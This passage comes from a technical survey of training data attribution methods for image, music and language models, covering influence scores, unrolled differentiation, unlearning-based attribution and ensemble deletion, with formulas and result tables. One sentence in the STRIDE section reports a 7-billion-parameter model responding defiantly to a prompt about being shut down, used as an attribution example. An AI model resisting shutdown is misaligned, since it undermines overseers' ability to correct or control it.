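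δ_{t+1} ≈ (I − η_t H_t) δ_t.

If training used z once, at step k of a run with T steps, the final difference is

δ_T ≈ (I − η_{T−1} H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{k+1} H_{k+1}) (η_k/b) g_z(θ_k).

If training used z several times, the contributions add up. The **SGD-influence** score is g_qᵀ δ_T, with g_q taken at the end of training. (SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the plain update rule that the formula assumes.)

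The factors I − η_t H_t determine whether later training shrinks or amplifies a change. With a learning rate of 0.1, a change along a direction of curvature 1 shrinks by 10% per step, so about 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps. Along a direction of curvature −0.1, the change grows by 1% per step and is more than 20,000 times larger after 1,000 steps.

In the three-step regression, each factor is 1 − 0.1 × 14/3 = 0.533. The gradients on (1, 1) are −1, −0.233 and 0.176, and the formula multiplies them by 0.284, 0.533 and 1. The resulting score is −0.012, close to the true effect of −0.014.

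Computing δ_T separately for every training example would be slow. Hara and colleagues instead start from the query gradient and work backwards, replacing a vector u with u − η_t H_t u at each step. The dot products of u with the gradients in each batch give the scores for all the training examples in a single backward pass. The method needs only Hessian-vector products, but the program must save the parameters from every step.

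To check the scores, Hara and colleagues trained logistic regressions and tiny networks on 200 examples, then repeated training without each example in turn. For the networks, the average rank agreement (Kendall's τ) between the scores and the retraining results was 0.45 to 0.75 on three datasets, compared with 0.27 to 0.54 for Koh and Liang's method. For logistic regression, it was 0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.70 to 0.85. They also proved an error bound for non-convex losses, but it grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, even if they reduce the learning rate for longer runs.

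For larger networks, they saved time by going back through only the last pass over the data. Removing the 10 to 100 images that this version rated most harmful significantly reduced errors on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. But in the main experiment they removed the images only from the last of 20 passes, so it did not test influence from earlier in training.

### Averaging over stretches of training with SOURCE

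Saving every step is impractical for large models. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that no one had applied the exact calculation to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. The paper's method, SOURCE, needs only a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradient, the average Hessian and the learning rate as constant within each.

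Consider a segment of K steps with learning rate η, and a direction of curvature h. Multiplying K factors of 1 − ηh gives approximately exp(−ηKh), the fraction of an earlier change that survives the segment. With ηK = 10, almost nothing survives where the curvature is 1, but 90% survives where it is 0.01. For a change that originates within the segment, SOURCE adds up the contributions from all K steps. This multiplies the average gradient on the example by

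(1/n) (1 − exp(−ηKh)) / h.

In steep directions this is close to 1/(nh), as in the ordinary influence formula. In flat directions it approaches ηK/n, because a fixed number of steps can move the parameters only a limited distance. The formula behaves much like 1/(h + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), so an ordinary damped influence function is roughly SOURCE with one segment. In SOURCE, the amount of training determines the damping value, which users otherwise have to choose.

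Segments also suit models trained in several stages. To score a pretraining example for a fine-tuned model, SOURCE computes the change the example causes during pretraining and multiplies it by the fraction that remains after fine-tuning. That fraction depends on the actual learning rate and number of steps, whereas Bao and colleagues' two-stage formula uses an added penalty.

SOURCE uses EK-FAC to approximate the curvature at each checkpoint. With the six checkpoints used in the experiments, it takes about six times as much computation as computing EK-FAC influence scores for one model. A faster version averages the parameters in each segment first, so the extra computation depends on the number of segments rather than the number of checkpoints.

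Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models with 560,000 to 120 million parameters. They retrained the models on 100 random subsets of the data, up to 100 times per subset. SOURCE generally predicted the average results better than earlier methods did, and its advantage was clearest for models that had not converged or had gone through several training stages.

SOURCE is less accurate when gradients change quickly within a segment. For the three-step regression, a single segment gives a score of −0.030, which has the right sign but is twice the true size. More segments would reduce this error but require more computation.

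### Differentiating the whole run with MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid these approximations by differentiating the query loss through every step of the actual training run. They also change the question. Let f be the query loss after training on a given dataset and f̂ a method's prediction of it. Because training is random, the expected squared error has two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²].

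The first part is the reducible error, which a better attribution method could remove. The second is the irreducible error, the variation between runs on the same data, which no attribution method can predict.

In the single-model setting, Ilyas and Engstrom fix the initial parameters, the data order and every other random choice, so each dataset produces exactly one model and the irreducible error is zero. Removing an example means setting its weight to zero and leaving everything else unchanged. The scores describe how this particular model would have differed. To learn about training in general, one has to average over several runs with different random choices.

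MAGIC works in three steps:

1. Train the model and compute the gradient of the query loss with respect to the final parameters.
2. Go back one update at a time. At each update, compute how the weights of the examples in the batch affect the query loss through that update, and add the result to their totals.
3. Use the chain rule to turn the gradient with respect to the state after the update into the gradient with respect to the state before it, then continue to the previous update.

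The state includes the parameters and any running averages the optimiser keeps. The totals give the effect of increasing an example's weight, so reversing their signs gives the influence scores. For plain gradient descent, the third step multiplies by I − η_t H_t, so the scores equal SGD-influence computed over the entire run. MAGIC's scores are the exact first derivative, but they still give only a linear approximation of the effect of removing examples.

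#### Rebuilding the training states with REPLAY

The backward pass needs the training states in reverse order, and storing them all takes too much space. For a model with 2 billion parameters and an optimiser that keeps two running averages per parameter, each state takes about 24 GB at 32-bit precision, so storing the states for 10,000 steps would take about 240 TB.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduced REPLAY, the algorithm MAGIC uses to avoid storing every training state. REPLAY divides the run into k segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment from its saved state, divides it into k smaller segments, and repeats this process on the last of those until it has k consecutive states in memory. After differentiating through those states, it deletes them and rebuilds the previous group.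 This works only if repeating a step gives exactly the same result, so training must be deterministic.

REPLAY stores on the order of k log_k T states and performs the training steps 1 + log_k T times. With T = 10,000 and k = 10, it stores about 40 states (1 terabyte in the example above) and runs training five times.

#### The smoothness requirement

An exact derivative is useful only if it stays roughly the same as the example weights change. Reducing a weight by 2% then has about twice the effect of reducing it by 1%, so a straight line can predict the result. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often gave infinite or unhelpful derivatives.

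One way to measure how smoothly training responds to changes in the data is to train three times: on the original data, with a small change to the data, and with twice that change. The measure compares the direction in which each parameter moves over the two halves of the change, gives more weight to parameters that move further, and ranges from −1 to 1. In tests on a small image network, widening the network, scaling down its final outputs and moving its normalisation layers before the activation functions all made training smoother, with a small loss of accuracy.

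MAGIC may not be able to explain an existing model, because a developer may have to change the training routine before training starts to meet the requirement. Ilyas and Engstrom also suggest training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the resulting model as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps.

#### Tests against retraining

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random parts of the training data, retrained with all random choices fixed and computed the LDS. For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 when they removed 1% of the images, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, using low-rank adaptation. MAGIC's LDS there was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than chance.

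MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes. Scores from TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same graph. Part of MAGIC's advantage comes from the single-model setting, because TRAK averages over several models and is not designed to predict the peculiarities of one run. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as the share of data removed rose to 20%.

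### Accounting for the optimiser

SGD-influence assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train most language models with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradients and of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of each parameter's update. Removing an example changes both averages, which affects later updates even where the curvature is zero.

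Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, divide the errors of trajectory methods into three groups: a mismatch between the formula and the actual training procedure, approximations in the algorithm, and numerical effects such as rounding. The main mismatch they identify is that the formula assumes the wrong optimiser. Their correction, AdamW-influence, follows the change through the parameters and AdamW's two running averages together, which takes about three times as much computation as the SGD version.

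To test it, they removed an example from a single update, repeated the rest of training and compared the actual change in loss with the predicted change. The table gives rank correlations at the highest and lowest of three learning rates. All the models were trained with AdamW.

| Model and data | Highest rate, SGD formula | Highest rate, AdamW formula | Lowest rate, SGD formula | Lowest rate, AdamW formula |
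|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.075 | 0.205 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.372 | 0.734 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.156 | 0.276 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped in every case, but the correlation for Llama was still only 0.276 at the highest learning rate. A high learning rate makes each update larger, so the linear approximation at each step is less accurate. Errors also accumulate over the steps that remain after the removal. In the MNIST tests, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when the batch came near the end of training, even at the highest rate.

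Two other approximations may also have lowered the correlations. AdamW-influence estimates the Hessian from gradients, and for Llama it used ten random selections of only 256 parameters each. MAGIC avoids both approximations and differentiates through the optimiser used in training. AdamW-influence has the advantage of computing a vector for each training example once and reusing it for every query.

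Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. On the MNIST networks, the rank correlation between the estimated error and the actual error in the parameters was between 0.83 and 0.89. A user could therefore identify the scores least likely to be accurate.

### Long runs and short windows

Ilyas and Engstrom's language-model tests covered fine-tuning, which is much shorter than pretraining. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, which they trained from scratch. Half the training data was web text and half was synthetic arithmetic in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal procedures and code. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply, which was the order used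 in the queries.

MAGIC failed over the full run of the 86-million-parameter model. The gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards through training. At 0.5%, it would grow by a factor of about 10⁶⁶ over the run's 30,518 steps, far beyond the largest number 32-bit arithmetic can represent (about 3 × 10³⁸). As a result, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined.

Limiting the size of the gradient during the backward pass kept all the scores finite but did not make them accurate. The LDS was 0.217 for one random seed and 0.168 for another, neither significantly different from zero. Each LDS was computed from only 12 retraining subsets, so a weak relationship remains possible. Changing the optimiser to damp its updates more strongly also failed, because the model then did not learn the arithmetic.

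Short windows worked much better. Lee and colleagues started from four checkpoints of the larger model, taken before, during and after it learned the skill, and computed scores for only the next 100 steps from each. To test the scores, they removed random subsets of the data from those steps and retrained from the same checkpoint. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four windows and at least 0.99 in three of them. Gradient dot products at a single checkpoint had an LDS near zero.

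The safe window length depends on the training setup. For the smaller model, a 400-step window had an LDS of −0.08. Reducing the batch size from 512 to 64 lowered the LDS to 0.08, but smaller batches meant more steps for the same data, so the experiment does not separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of steps. A high LDS in a short window does not measure what the model had already learned from earlier data.

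Even accurate scores applied only to a single training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the rankings of the same blocks of text were almost uncorrelated between runs (−0.01 to 0.09). Patterns across data formats were more stable. Worked examples and single facts were two to three times as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the training data overall.

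Lee and colleagues then tested each format's overall effect by removing it for eight passes over a set of 25,600 blocks, starting when the skill first appeared. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the same number of random blocks was removed. Without single facts, it solved 126. The scores of individual worked examples were both positive and negative and averaged close to zero, so adding up the scores would not have shown how much the model depended on the format. The test problems used the same format as the worked examples, which may account for part of the drop.

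### Sharing backward passes between queries

MAGIC's backward pass starts from the gradient of one query, so each query needs its own pass back through the training run. Each pass takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One CIFAR-10 query took 15 minutes on one A100 GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer. However, extra queries add little computation for TRAK and EK-FAC, whereas scoring 500 queries with MAGIC would take as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

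One pass is enough to compute the exact derivative of the total or average loss on many queries. Differentiation is linear, so the pass can start from the sum or average of the query gradients. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property to estimate separate scores for each query from fewer passes than there are queries.

The MAGE and SPELL algorithms start each backward pass from a weighted combination of query gradients, and the pass returns the same combination of the queries' score lists. After several passes, the algorithms approximate each query's list by the closest mixture of the lists measured so far. Finding that mixture requires the dot product of each query's unknown list with each measured list. A forward pass provides these dot products for all queries at once. It calculates how the final parameters would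 respond if the example weights changed in proportion to a measured list, then takes the dot product of that response with each query gradient.

The algorithms differ in how they choose the combinations. MAGE picks those that capture the most variation in the query gradients, to reproduce the full table of scores as closely as possible, so queries with large scores dominate the choice. SPELL follows MAGE for a few passes, then uses the estimated size of each query's scores to give all queries similar importance. This suits the LDS, which does not depend on the scale of the scores.

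Chen and colleagues tested both on 500 queries, using a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories. The table gives the average LDS when they removed 1% of the training data.

| Method | Images, 50 passes | Images, 100 passes | Stories, 50 passes | Stories, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query per pass | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
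| Random combinations | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| MAGE | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

With a separate pass for each of the 500 queries, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.91 on images and 0.995 on stories. SPELL did best when the number of passes was limited, but with a tenth of the backward passes, its LDS was still more than 60% lower than MAGIC's. After 100 passes, MAGE reproduced the table of image scores with a relative error of 16%, compared with 78% for SPELL, but its LDS was lower than SPELL's because much of the remaining error was in queries with small scores.

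## Methods that fine-tune the finished model to find influential data

MAGIC needs a backward pass through the whole training run for every query. Several other methods instead train the finished model a little further. Most train it either to reproduce the query or to forget it (unlearning), then check which training examples' losses changed most.

### Reversing the roles of query and training example

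Suppose we move the parameters one step of size η in the direction that raises the query loss, so that θ′ = θ + ηg_q. To first order, the loss on a training example z changes by

ℓ(z, θ′) − ℓ(z, θ) ≈ η g_zᵀ g_q.

This is the gradient dot product, multiplied by η. If we also multiply the step by the inverse Hessian, so that θ′ = θ + ηH⁻¹g_q, the change becomes

ℓ(z, θ′) − ℓ(z, θ) ≈ η g_zᵀ H⁻¹ g_q.

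With η = 1/n, this is the influence score, because H is symmetric and so the two gradients can swap places. A rise in the loss on z means z helped the model on the query.

Only the query needs a gradient. For the training examples, the program computes losses before and after the step, so it has no gradients to store. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, report that computing gradients for one image model took up to 11 times as long and used up to five times as much memory as running it forwards. But every new query needs another pass over the training data, whereas LoGra can reuse its saved gradients.

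The scores also depend on the step size. In the three-point regression with the query (2, 2), a step of H⁻¹g_q/n moves the slope from 1.643 to 1.827. The loss on (1, 1) rises by 0.135, close to the 0.132 from refitting. The loss on (3, 6) falls by 0.439, which has the right sign but is about half the true effect of −0.827. A step four times as large would move the slope past 2, the value that fits (3, 6) perfectly, and the loss on that point would rise, making a harmful example appear helpful. In a neural network, a large step can also damage unrelated abilities, which raises the loss on examples unrelated to the query.

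Ko and colleagues tested the symmetry by retraining models. For logistic regression on three image datasets, they compared how removing a training image affected a test image with how adding that test image to the training set affected the training image. The correlations were at least 0.97, but the rank correlations were only 0.73 to 0.90. For a convolutional network, the effects of single images were too small to measure, so they used 30 groups of training images, with the share of wrong labels ranging from 0% to 100%. The correlations were 0.86 to 0.98, but groups that differ so much in quality are easier to rank than ordinary data.

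### Unlearning a generated image

At about the same time, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues developed the approach for diffusion models in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024). These models generate an image by removing noise in many steps, and their training loss measures how well they predict the noise added to a training image.

Simply raising the loss on the generated image gave attributions no better than chance. Wang and colleagues therefore minimise

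−ℓ(q, θ) + (n/2) (θ − θ\*)ᵀ F (θ − θ\*),

where θ\* are the trained parameters and F is a diagonal approximation of the Fisher matrix. The second term penalises changes that would raise the loss on the training data as a whole. The resulting update is

θ ← θ + (α/n) F⁻¹ g_q,

and the score for each training image is the rise in its loss. One very small update would give the influence function with F in place of H. The method may take larger or repeated steps, and it measures the new losses instead of estimating them from gradients. It changes only a small set of weights that connect the text prompt to the image, which worked better than changing all of them.

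Wang and colleagues tested their method by retraining from scratch. For each of 110 generated images, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 highest-scoring images from a set of 118,287 captioned photographs and trained a new model. Removing their method's top 500 raised the loss on the generated image as much as removing about 57,500 random photographs. The equivalent figure was 55,800 for D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for diffusion models, and 44,300 for visual similarity. The lead over D-TRAK was within the margin of error. Diffusion models usually produce nearly the same image from the same starting noise even after retraining, so the researchers also compared the images generated before and after the removals. D-TRAK's removals changed the pixels more than their own method's did.

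Unlearning one image took two minutes, but computing the losses on all the training images took about 20 hours, longer than the 16 hours needed to train the model. The best settings also varied between models. One update was enough for this model, while versions of the larger Stable Diffusion model needed 100 for good results.

### Sony AI's work on music and images

Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, adapted the method to a text-to-music diffusion model at Sony AI. They contrast this with earlier work that applied influence functions to a model trained on about 200 hours of piano music, and with methods that compare recordings using a separate audio model, which may not represent music in the same way as the generator.

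The researchers tried many settings for the unlearning method, measured how consistent it was, and compared its attributions with those from methods that do not estimate the effect of removal. Consistency is a proxy, because measuring it does not show whether the model would have produced different music without the tracks the method identifies. Complete Music Update (2026), a music-industry publication, noted a fairly big gap between the press coverage and what the paper demonstrated, although the technology could eventually support royalty payments.

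A later method from Sony AI has stronger evidence behind it, though only for images. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, call it MUCS. It continues ordinary training on the dataset while raising the loss on the generated image, by minimising

(average training loss) − 0.2 × min(query loss, L₀).

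L₀ is the loss of an untrained network. The cap stops the model from being pushed to do worse than an untrained one, and unlearning ends when the query loss reaches 95% of L₀. The number of steps therefore adapts to the image. The score for a training image is the average of

(new loss − old loss) / (new loss + old loss)

over 100 samples of noise. Dividing by the losses stops images with unusually high losses from dominating the ranking. MUCS uses the same noise samples for both models and every training image, because the loss varies greatly with the noise. Using different noise each time lowered accuracy by 19%, more than any other change the researchers tried.

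Serrà and colleagues also used retraining from scratch as the ground truth. They generated 20 images, removed the 2% of training images ranked most influential for each, retrained once without any of these, and generated the images again from the same noise. They repeated this six times. The table gives the probability that an image changes more after these removals than after random ones, averaged over four measures of image similarity, with 0.5 being chance. DAS is an influence-function method designed for diffusion models, and CLIP and DINO are image-recognition models used to measure similarity.

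| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 (paintings) | COCO (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' unlearning | 0.548 | 0.510 | 0.531 |
| Ko and colleagues' method | 0.539 | 0.642 | 0.624 |
| Similarity, CLIP | 0.660 | 0.654 | 0.716 |
| Similarity, DINO | 0.630 | 0.576 | 0.720 |
| DAS | 0.786 | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |

MUCS had the highest average on all three datasets, but its lead on COCO was small. It took 23 to 57 minutes per image on one H100 GPU, compared with 41 to 114 minutes for DAS.

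Wang and colleagues' method performed near chance in this comparison, much worse than in their own test. Serrà and colleagues tuned the two earlier unlearning methods only on CIFAR-10, which may have put them at a disadvantage on the other datasets. Wang and colleagues' method also selected many of the same training images for every query. Its lists for two different generated images shared 26% to 40% of their entries, compared with 2% by chance and 3% to 4% for MUCS. Because of this overlap, the test removed fewer images in total, which probably lowered the method's result further.

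Gradient-based scores can have the same problem. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, tested six such methods on four music models and found in every case that part of the scores was common to all outputs. They isolate this part by averaging each training example's standardised scores over all outputs. They subtract it and average the rest within clusters of similar outputs. What remains after subtracting the cluster average is specific to one output. Without a correction like this, a royalty scheme based on the scores would pay for the same recordings whatever the model generated.

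### Training towards and away from a generated text

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called DABGO. It trains two copies of a language model for ten steps each, one to make a generated text less likely and the other to make it more likely, using the same Fisher-based update as Wang and colleagues. The score for a training passage is the absolute difference between the two copies' losses on that passage.

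Using both directions reduces the error from a large step. If the two copies have moved by δ and −δ, then

ℓ(z, θ + δ) − ℓ(z, θ − δ) ≈ 2 g_zᵀ δ,

because the curvature terms cancel. In the three-point regression with a step of H⁻¹g_q/n in each direction, half this difference for (3, 6) is exactly −0.590, the influence score. A step four times as large gives exactly four times that value, so the sign stays right, whereas with a single large step it would flip. Ten separate steps in a neural network will not be perfectly symmetrical, so the cancellation there is only partial. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign, so DABGO cannot distinguish a passage that helped from one that harmed.

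Berdoz and colleagues trained small models from scratch on Wikipedia abstracts and on books from Project Gutenberg. As a proxy for ground truth, they mainly measured how much the generated text's probability changed, in either direction, after one more training step on the highest-ranked passages, which is similar to LoRIF's test. With the top three passages, the average change on Wikipedia was 101% for DABGO, 91% for BM25 keyword matching, 6% for the gradient method TrackStar and 4% for random passages. The change fell to 83% when DABGO trained the model only away from the text, and to 23% when it trained only towards it. With a single passage, BM25 did better than DABGO.

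This proxy favours the method because, to first order, the same gradient product determines how a step on a passage changes the query loss and how a step on the query changes the passage's loss. A retraining check is more informative, but it covered only four texts generated by the Gutenberg model. Removing DABGO's top 20, 50 or 100 passages and retraining from scratch raised the loss on those texts more than removing the top passages chosen by BM25, TrackStar or a text-similarity method. DABGO needs two passes over the training data per query, and Berdoz and colleagues consider it impractical for industrial-scale models.

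### Unlearning a whole group

*GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original direction: it makes the model forget a group of training images, such as an artistic style, and then measures how well the model still explains the query. Because the model forgets the whole group at once, the score can include interactions between the images, which adding up individual scores would miss.

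A group's score is how much the ELBO, a computable lower bound on the log-probability that the model gives the image, falls after the model unlearns that group. A positive score means the group helped. The unlearned models can be prepared in advance and reused for every query, but each group needs its own model, and the groups must be chosen beforehand and cannot overlap. The unlearning is also approximate, whereas some ensembles allow exact deletion.

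GUDA makes a model forget a class of CIFAR-10 images by training it to turn noisy versions of those images into similar images from the other classes. To make a model forget a style, GUDA trains it to respond to a prompt for that style as the original model responds to a prompt for the same content in another style. In both cases, a second loss term keeps the model's predictions on the remaining data close to the original model's.

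For CIFAR-10, the ground truth came from ten models retrained from scratch, each without one class. GUDA's most influential class matched the one found by retraining for 72.7% of 2,048 generated images. Summarising DAS's individual scores by class gave 71.6%, and CLIP similarity gave 66.2%. GUDA had a clearer advantage over DAS in speed, taking two hours compared with 35 for DAS and 208 for retraining.

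Murata and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 60 styles and scored 16 of them. For the ground truth, they repeated the fine-tuning from the same pretrained model with one style left out, so the test doesn't measure the influence of anything the model learned about that style in pretraining. GUDA identified the same most influential style as retraining for 45.6% of 320 images, compared with 33.8% for CLIP similarity and 4.7% (about chance) for Wang and colleagues' method. The full rankings agreed only weakly with retraining, with a rank correlation of 0.24 for GUDA, so its scores are better for finding the main style than for dividing credit among all the styles.

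### Recovering individual scores from subsets

Datamodels estimate individual scores by training many models on different subsets of the data. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, replace those models with small add-ons to one frozen language model. The method has three steps:

1. Assign each training example to several of K overlapping subsets. For each subset, train an add-on that reads the model's internal activations and shifts its output scores.
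2. Apply each add-on to the query and record how far the query loss falls. These K measurements form a vector y.
3. Find individual scores w that explain the measurements, by minimising ½‖y − Mw‖² + λ‖w‖₁, where M records which examples belong to which subset.

There are far fewer measurements than training examples, so many sets of scores would fit equally well. The last term favours solutions in which most scores are zero. Mathematical results on such problems show that if only k of n examples matter, they can be identified using a number of suitable subsets proportional to k log(n/k). For 50 influential examples among 11.4 million, k log(n/k) is about 617, and Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets. The guarantee holds only if the examples' effects add together and few examples matter. It covers only the step from measurements to scores, so it does not show that the add-ons behave like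 retrained models.

Each add-on learns to make the texts in its subset more likely while leaving predictions on other texts mostly unchanged. This step doesn't use a retrained model, so the add-on imitates the effect of extra training on the subset, which may differ from the effect of leaving the subset out. Another term in the training objective encourages the add-ons' effects to add up.

The main test was the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which compares a method's predictions with the results of retraining, here on 256 subsets of the pretraining data. On four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE scored between 0.16 and 0.18 and LoGra between 0.11 and 0.13. AirRep, which learns text representations for attribution, scored between 0.14 and 0.16 on the three smaller models and was too slow for the largest. STRIDE took 9.9 hours on the largest model, compared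 with an estimated 52 hours for LoGra and 116 for AirRep. STRIDE was the most accurate method in this test, but an LDS below 0.2 means its predictions were only weakly related to the measured effects.

On fine-tuned models, STRIDE had the highest LDS on two instruction datasets and AirRep on two others. Dagli and colleagues also applied STRIDE to larger models but did not run a removal test on them. When a 7-billion-parameter model responded defiantly to a prompt about being shut down, the top-ranked text was a legal brief about US government shutdowns. The shared word may explain the match, and only retraining the model without the brief could show whether it affected the response.

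## How much a single training example matters

When influence scores don't match the results of retraining, the method may be estimating the effect of removing an example badly, or removing it may change almost nothing. In the second case, a better estimate of the curvature cannot help.

### One example against training randomness

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) compared the effect of one training image with the variation between training runs. They used small datasets so that they could test every pairing of a training image with a test image. One had 150 training images and 900 test images of three handwritten digits from MNIST, and the other had 500 of each from CIFAR-10. They trained a network ten times on all the data and ten times without each training image, and kept the last five checkpoints of every run.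 For each pairing, they tested whether the average change in loss differed from zero. A p-value below 0.05, the usual cut-off, means that noise alone would rarely produce so large a change.

When each run started from different random parameters, the average p-value for a two-layer network was 0.33 on MNIST and 0.69 on CIFAR-10, so noise hid most of the effects. When every run started from the same parameters and only the data order varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.49. Initialisation was therefore the larger source of noise. More complex networks were also noisier. With the starting parameters fixed on MNIST, the average rose from 0.025 for the two-layer network to 0.37 for a three-layer network and 0.79 for a vision transformer. These p-values are rough because the test treats checkpoints from the same run as independent.

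A high p-value does not show that an image had no effect, only that these runs could not detect one. Suppose the query loss varies between runs with standard deviation σ, and removing an example shifts its average by δ. Averaging R independent runs with the example and R without it leaves a standard error of σ√(2/R). For the shift to be twice the standard error,

R = 8 (σ/δ)².

An effect one-tenth the size of the noise takes 800 runs on each side to detect, and an effect one-hundredth the size takes 80,000.

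A stable score can be inaccurate. On MNIST, the cosine similarity of gradients had an average p-value of 0.003, while the true effects it should estimate had an average p-value of 0.33. Nguyen and colleagues call such scores overconfident. They also found no correlation between average scores and average true effects for any method they tested.

A few pairings did show a consistent effect, and they appeared in most of the experiments. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only for pairings like these, but identifying them requires the repeated training that attribution methods are supposed to avoid.

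### Predicting the distribution of possible models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. In their view, attribution should predict how removing an example changes that whole distribution. This approach suits questions about training in general. A ranking from one run may be a poor guide to such questions, since the rankings of text blocks in *MathaMAGICal* barely transferred between random seeds.

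Removing a training example can change how much predictions vary between training runs, as well as their average. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. A method that measures only changes in the average would rank that point too low. On MNIST, they used influence functions to find images whose removal would reduce the variation between runs, and retraining confirmed the prediction. In a broader comparison, though, only unrolled differentiation could predict changes in variation. Like MAGIC, it differentiates through the training run.

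One paper describes leave-one-out effects as "not broken, just noisy". Its evidence comes from an experiment that used unrolled differentiation to predict the effect of removing single examples from the training data of a small network, which was trained to predict the strength of concrete. The predictions had almost no correlation with the results of individual runs, but the correlation approached 0.9 when the results were averaged over hundreds of runs for each removal. Some of the poor results in earlier retraining tests may therefore come from using too few runs. However, the experiment tested a trajectory method on a small network, so it does not show that influence functions would do as well on a large one.

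For influence functions, Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a justification that does not need a convex loss. They proved that if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and training settles into a local minimum, the derivative through the training run approaches

H⁺ g_z + (a component along exactly flat directions).

To approximate a sample of the models that training without z would have produced, one can train several models on the full data and shift each model's parameters by (1/n) H⁺ g_z. Here H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Hessian, which inverts the curvature where it is nonzero and ignores the flat directions.

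A second theorem is about a distribution concentrated on the parameters with the lowest loss. Of all small shifts to each model, the influence-function shift brings this distribution closest to the one obtained without the example, apart from smaller-order errors.

The first theorem requires that the gradient on the removed example have no component along flat directions at the minimum, and that the remaining curvatures not be arbitrarily close to zero. If training approaches a saddle point instead, the derivative should grow without limit. On the concrete data, the correlation between influence functions and unrolled differentiation reached about 0.9 late in training. Developers often stop training large models well before a minimum, so the theorem explains why the formula can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

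### Deleting a source exactly

Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT took a different approach: they built an image generator from which they could delete any source without retraining. A source can be one image, all the images of one person or all the works of one artist. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, describe the procedure:

1. Give each source its own code of 22 zeros and ones, with 11 of each.
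2. Train 22 diffusion models separately. The first model trains on every source whose code starts with a one, the second on every source with a one in second place, and so on.
3. Generate an image by averaging the 22 models' predictions at each step of removing noise.
4. To delete a source, switch off the 11 models that trained on it and generate the image again from the same starting noise.

There are 705,432 such codes, so 22 models are enough for that many sources. Because all the codes are different and have the same number of ones, each of the other sources was used to train at least one of the remaining models.

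Dai and Gifford measure how much any one source could have mattered by the **counterfactual radius**:

r(y) = max over sources s of d(y, y₋ₛ),

where y is the generated image, y₋ₛ is the image generated without source s, and d is a measure of the difference between them. If the radius is small, no single deletion changes the image much.

They published the full study in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), they trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. The ensembles' images were about as good, by standard measures, as those from 24 conventional models trained on the same data. The radius shrank as the training set grew, following an inverse power law:

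r ∝ N⁻ᵃ, with a > 0,

where N is the size of the training set. Each tenfold increase in data therefore divides the radius by the same factor. Dai and Gifford call this attribution decay.

Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, an article in a trade publication, describes two examples from the study. With a model trained on 1,336 artworks, deleting everything by the fifteenth-century painter Robert Campin substantially changed an image that resembled one of his paintings. With a model trained on 50,000, deleting everything by Thomas Jones left an image that resembled one of his paintings essentially unchanged. An output therefore often doesn't depend on the training image it most resembles.

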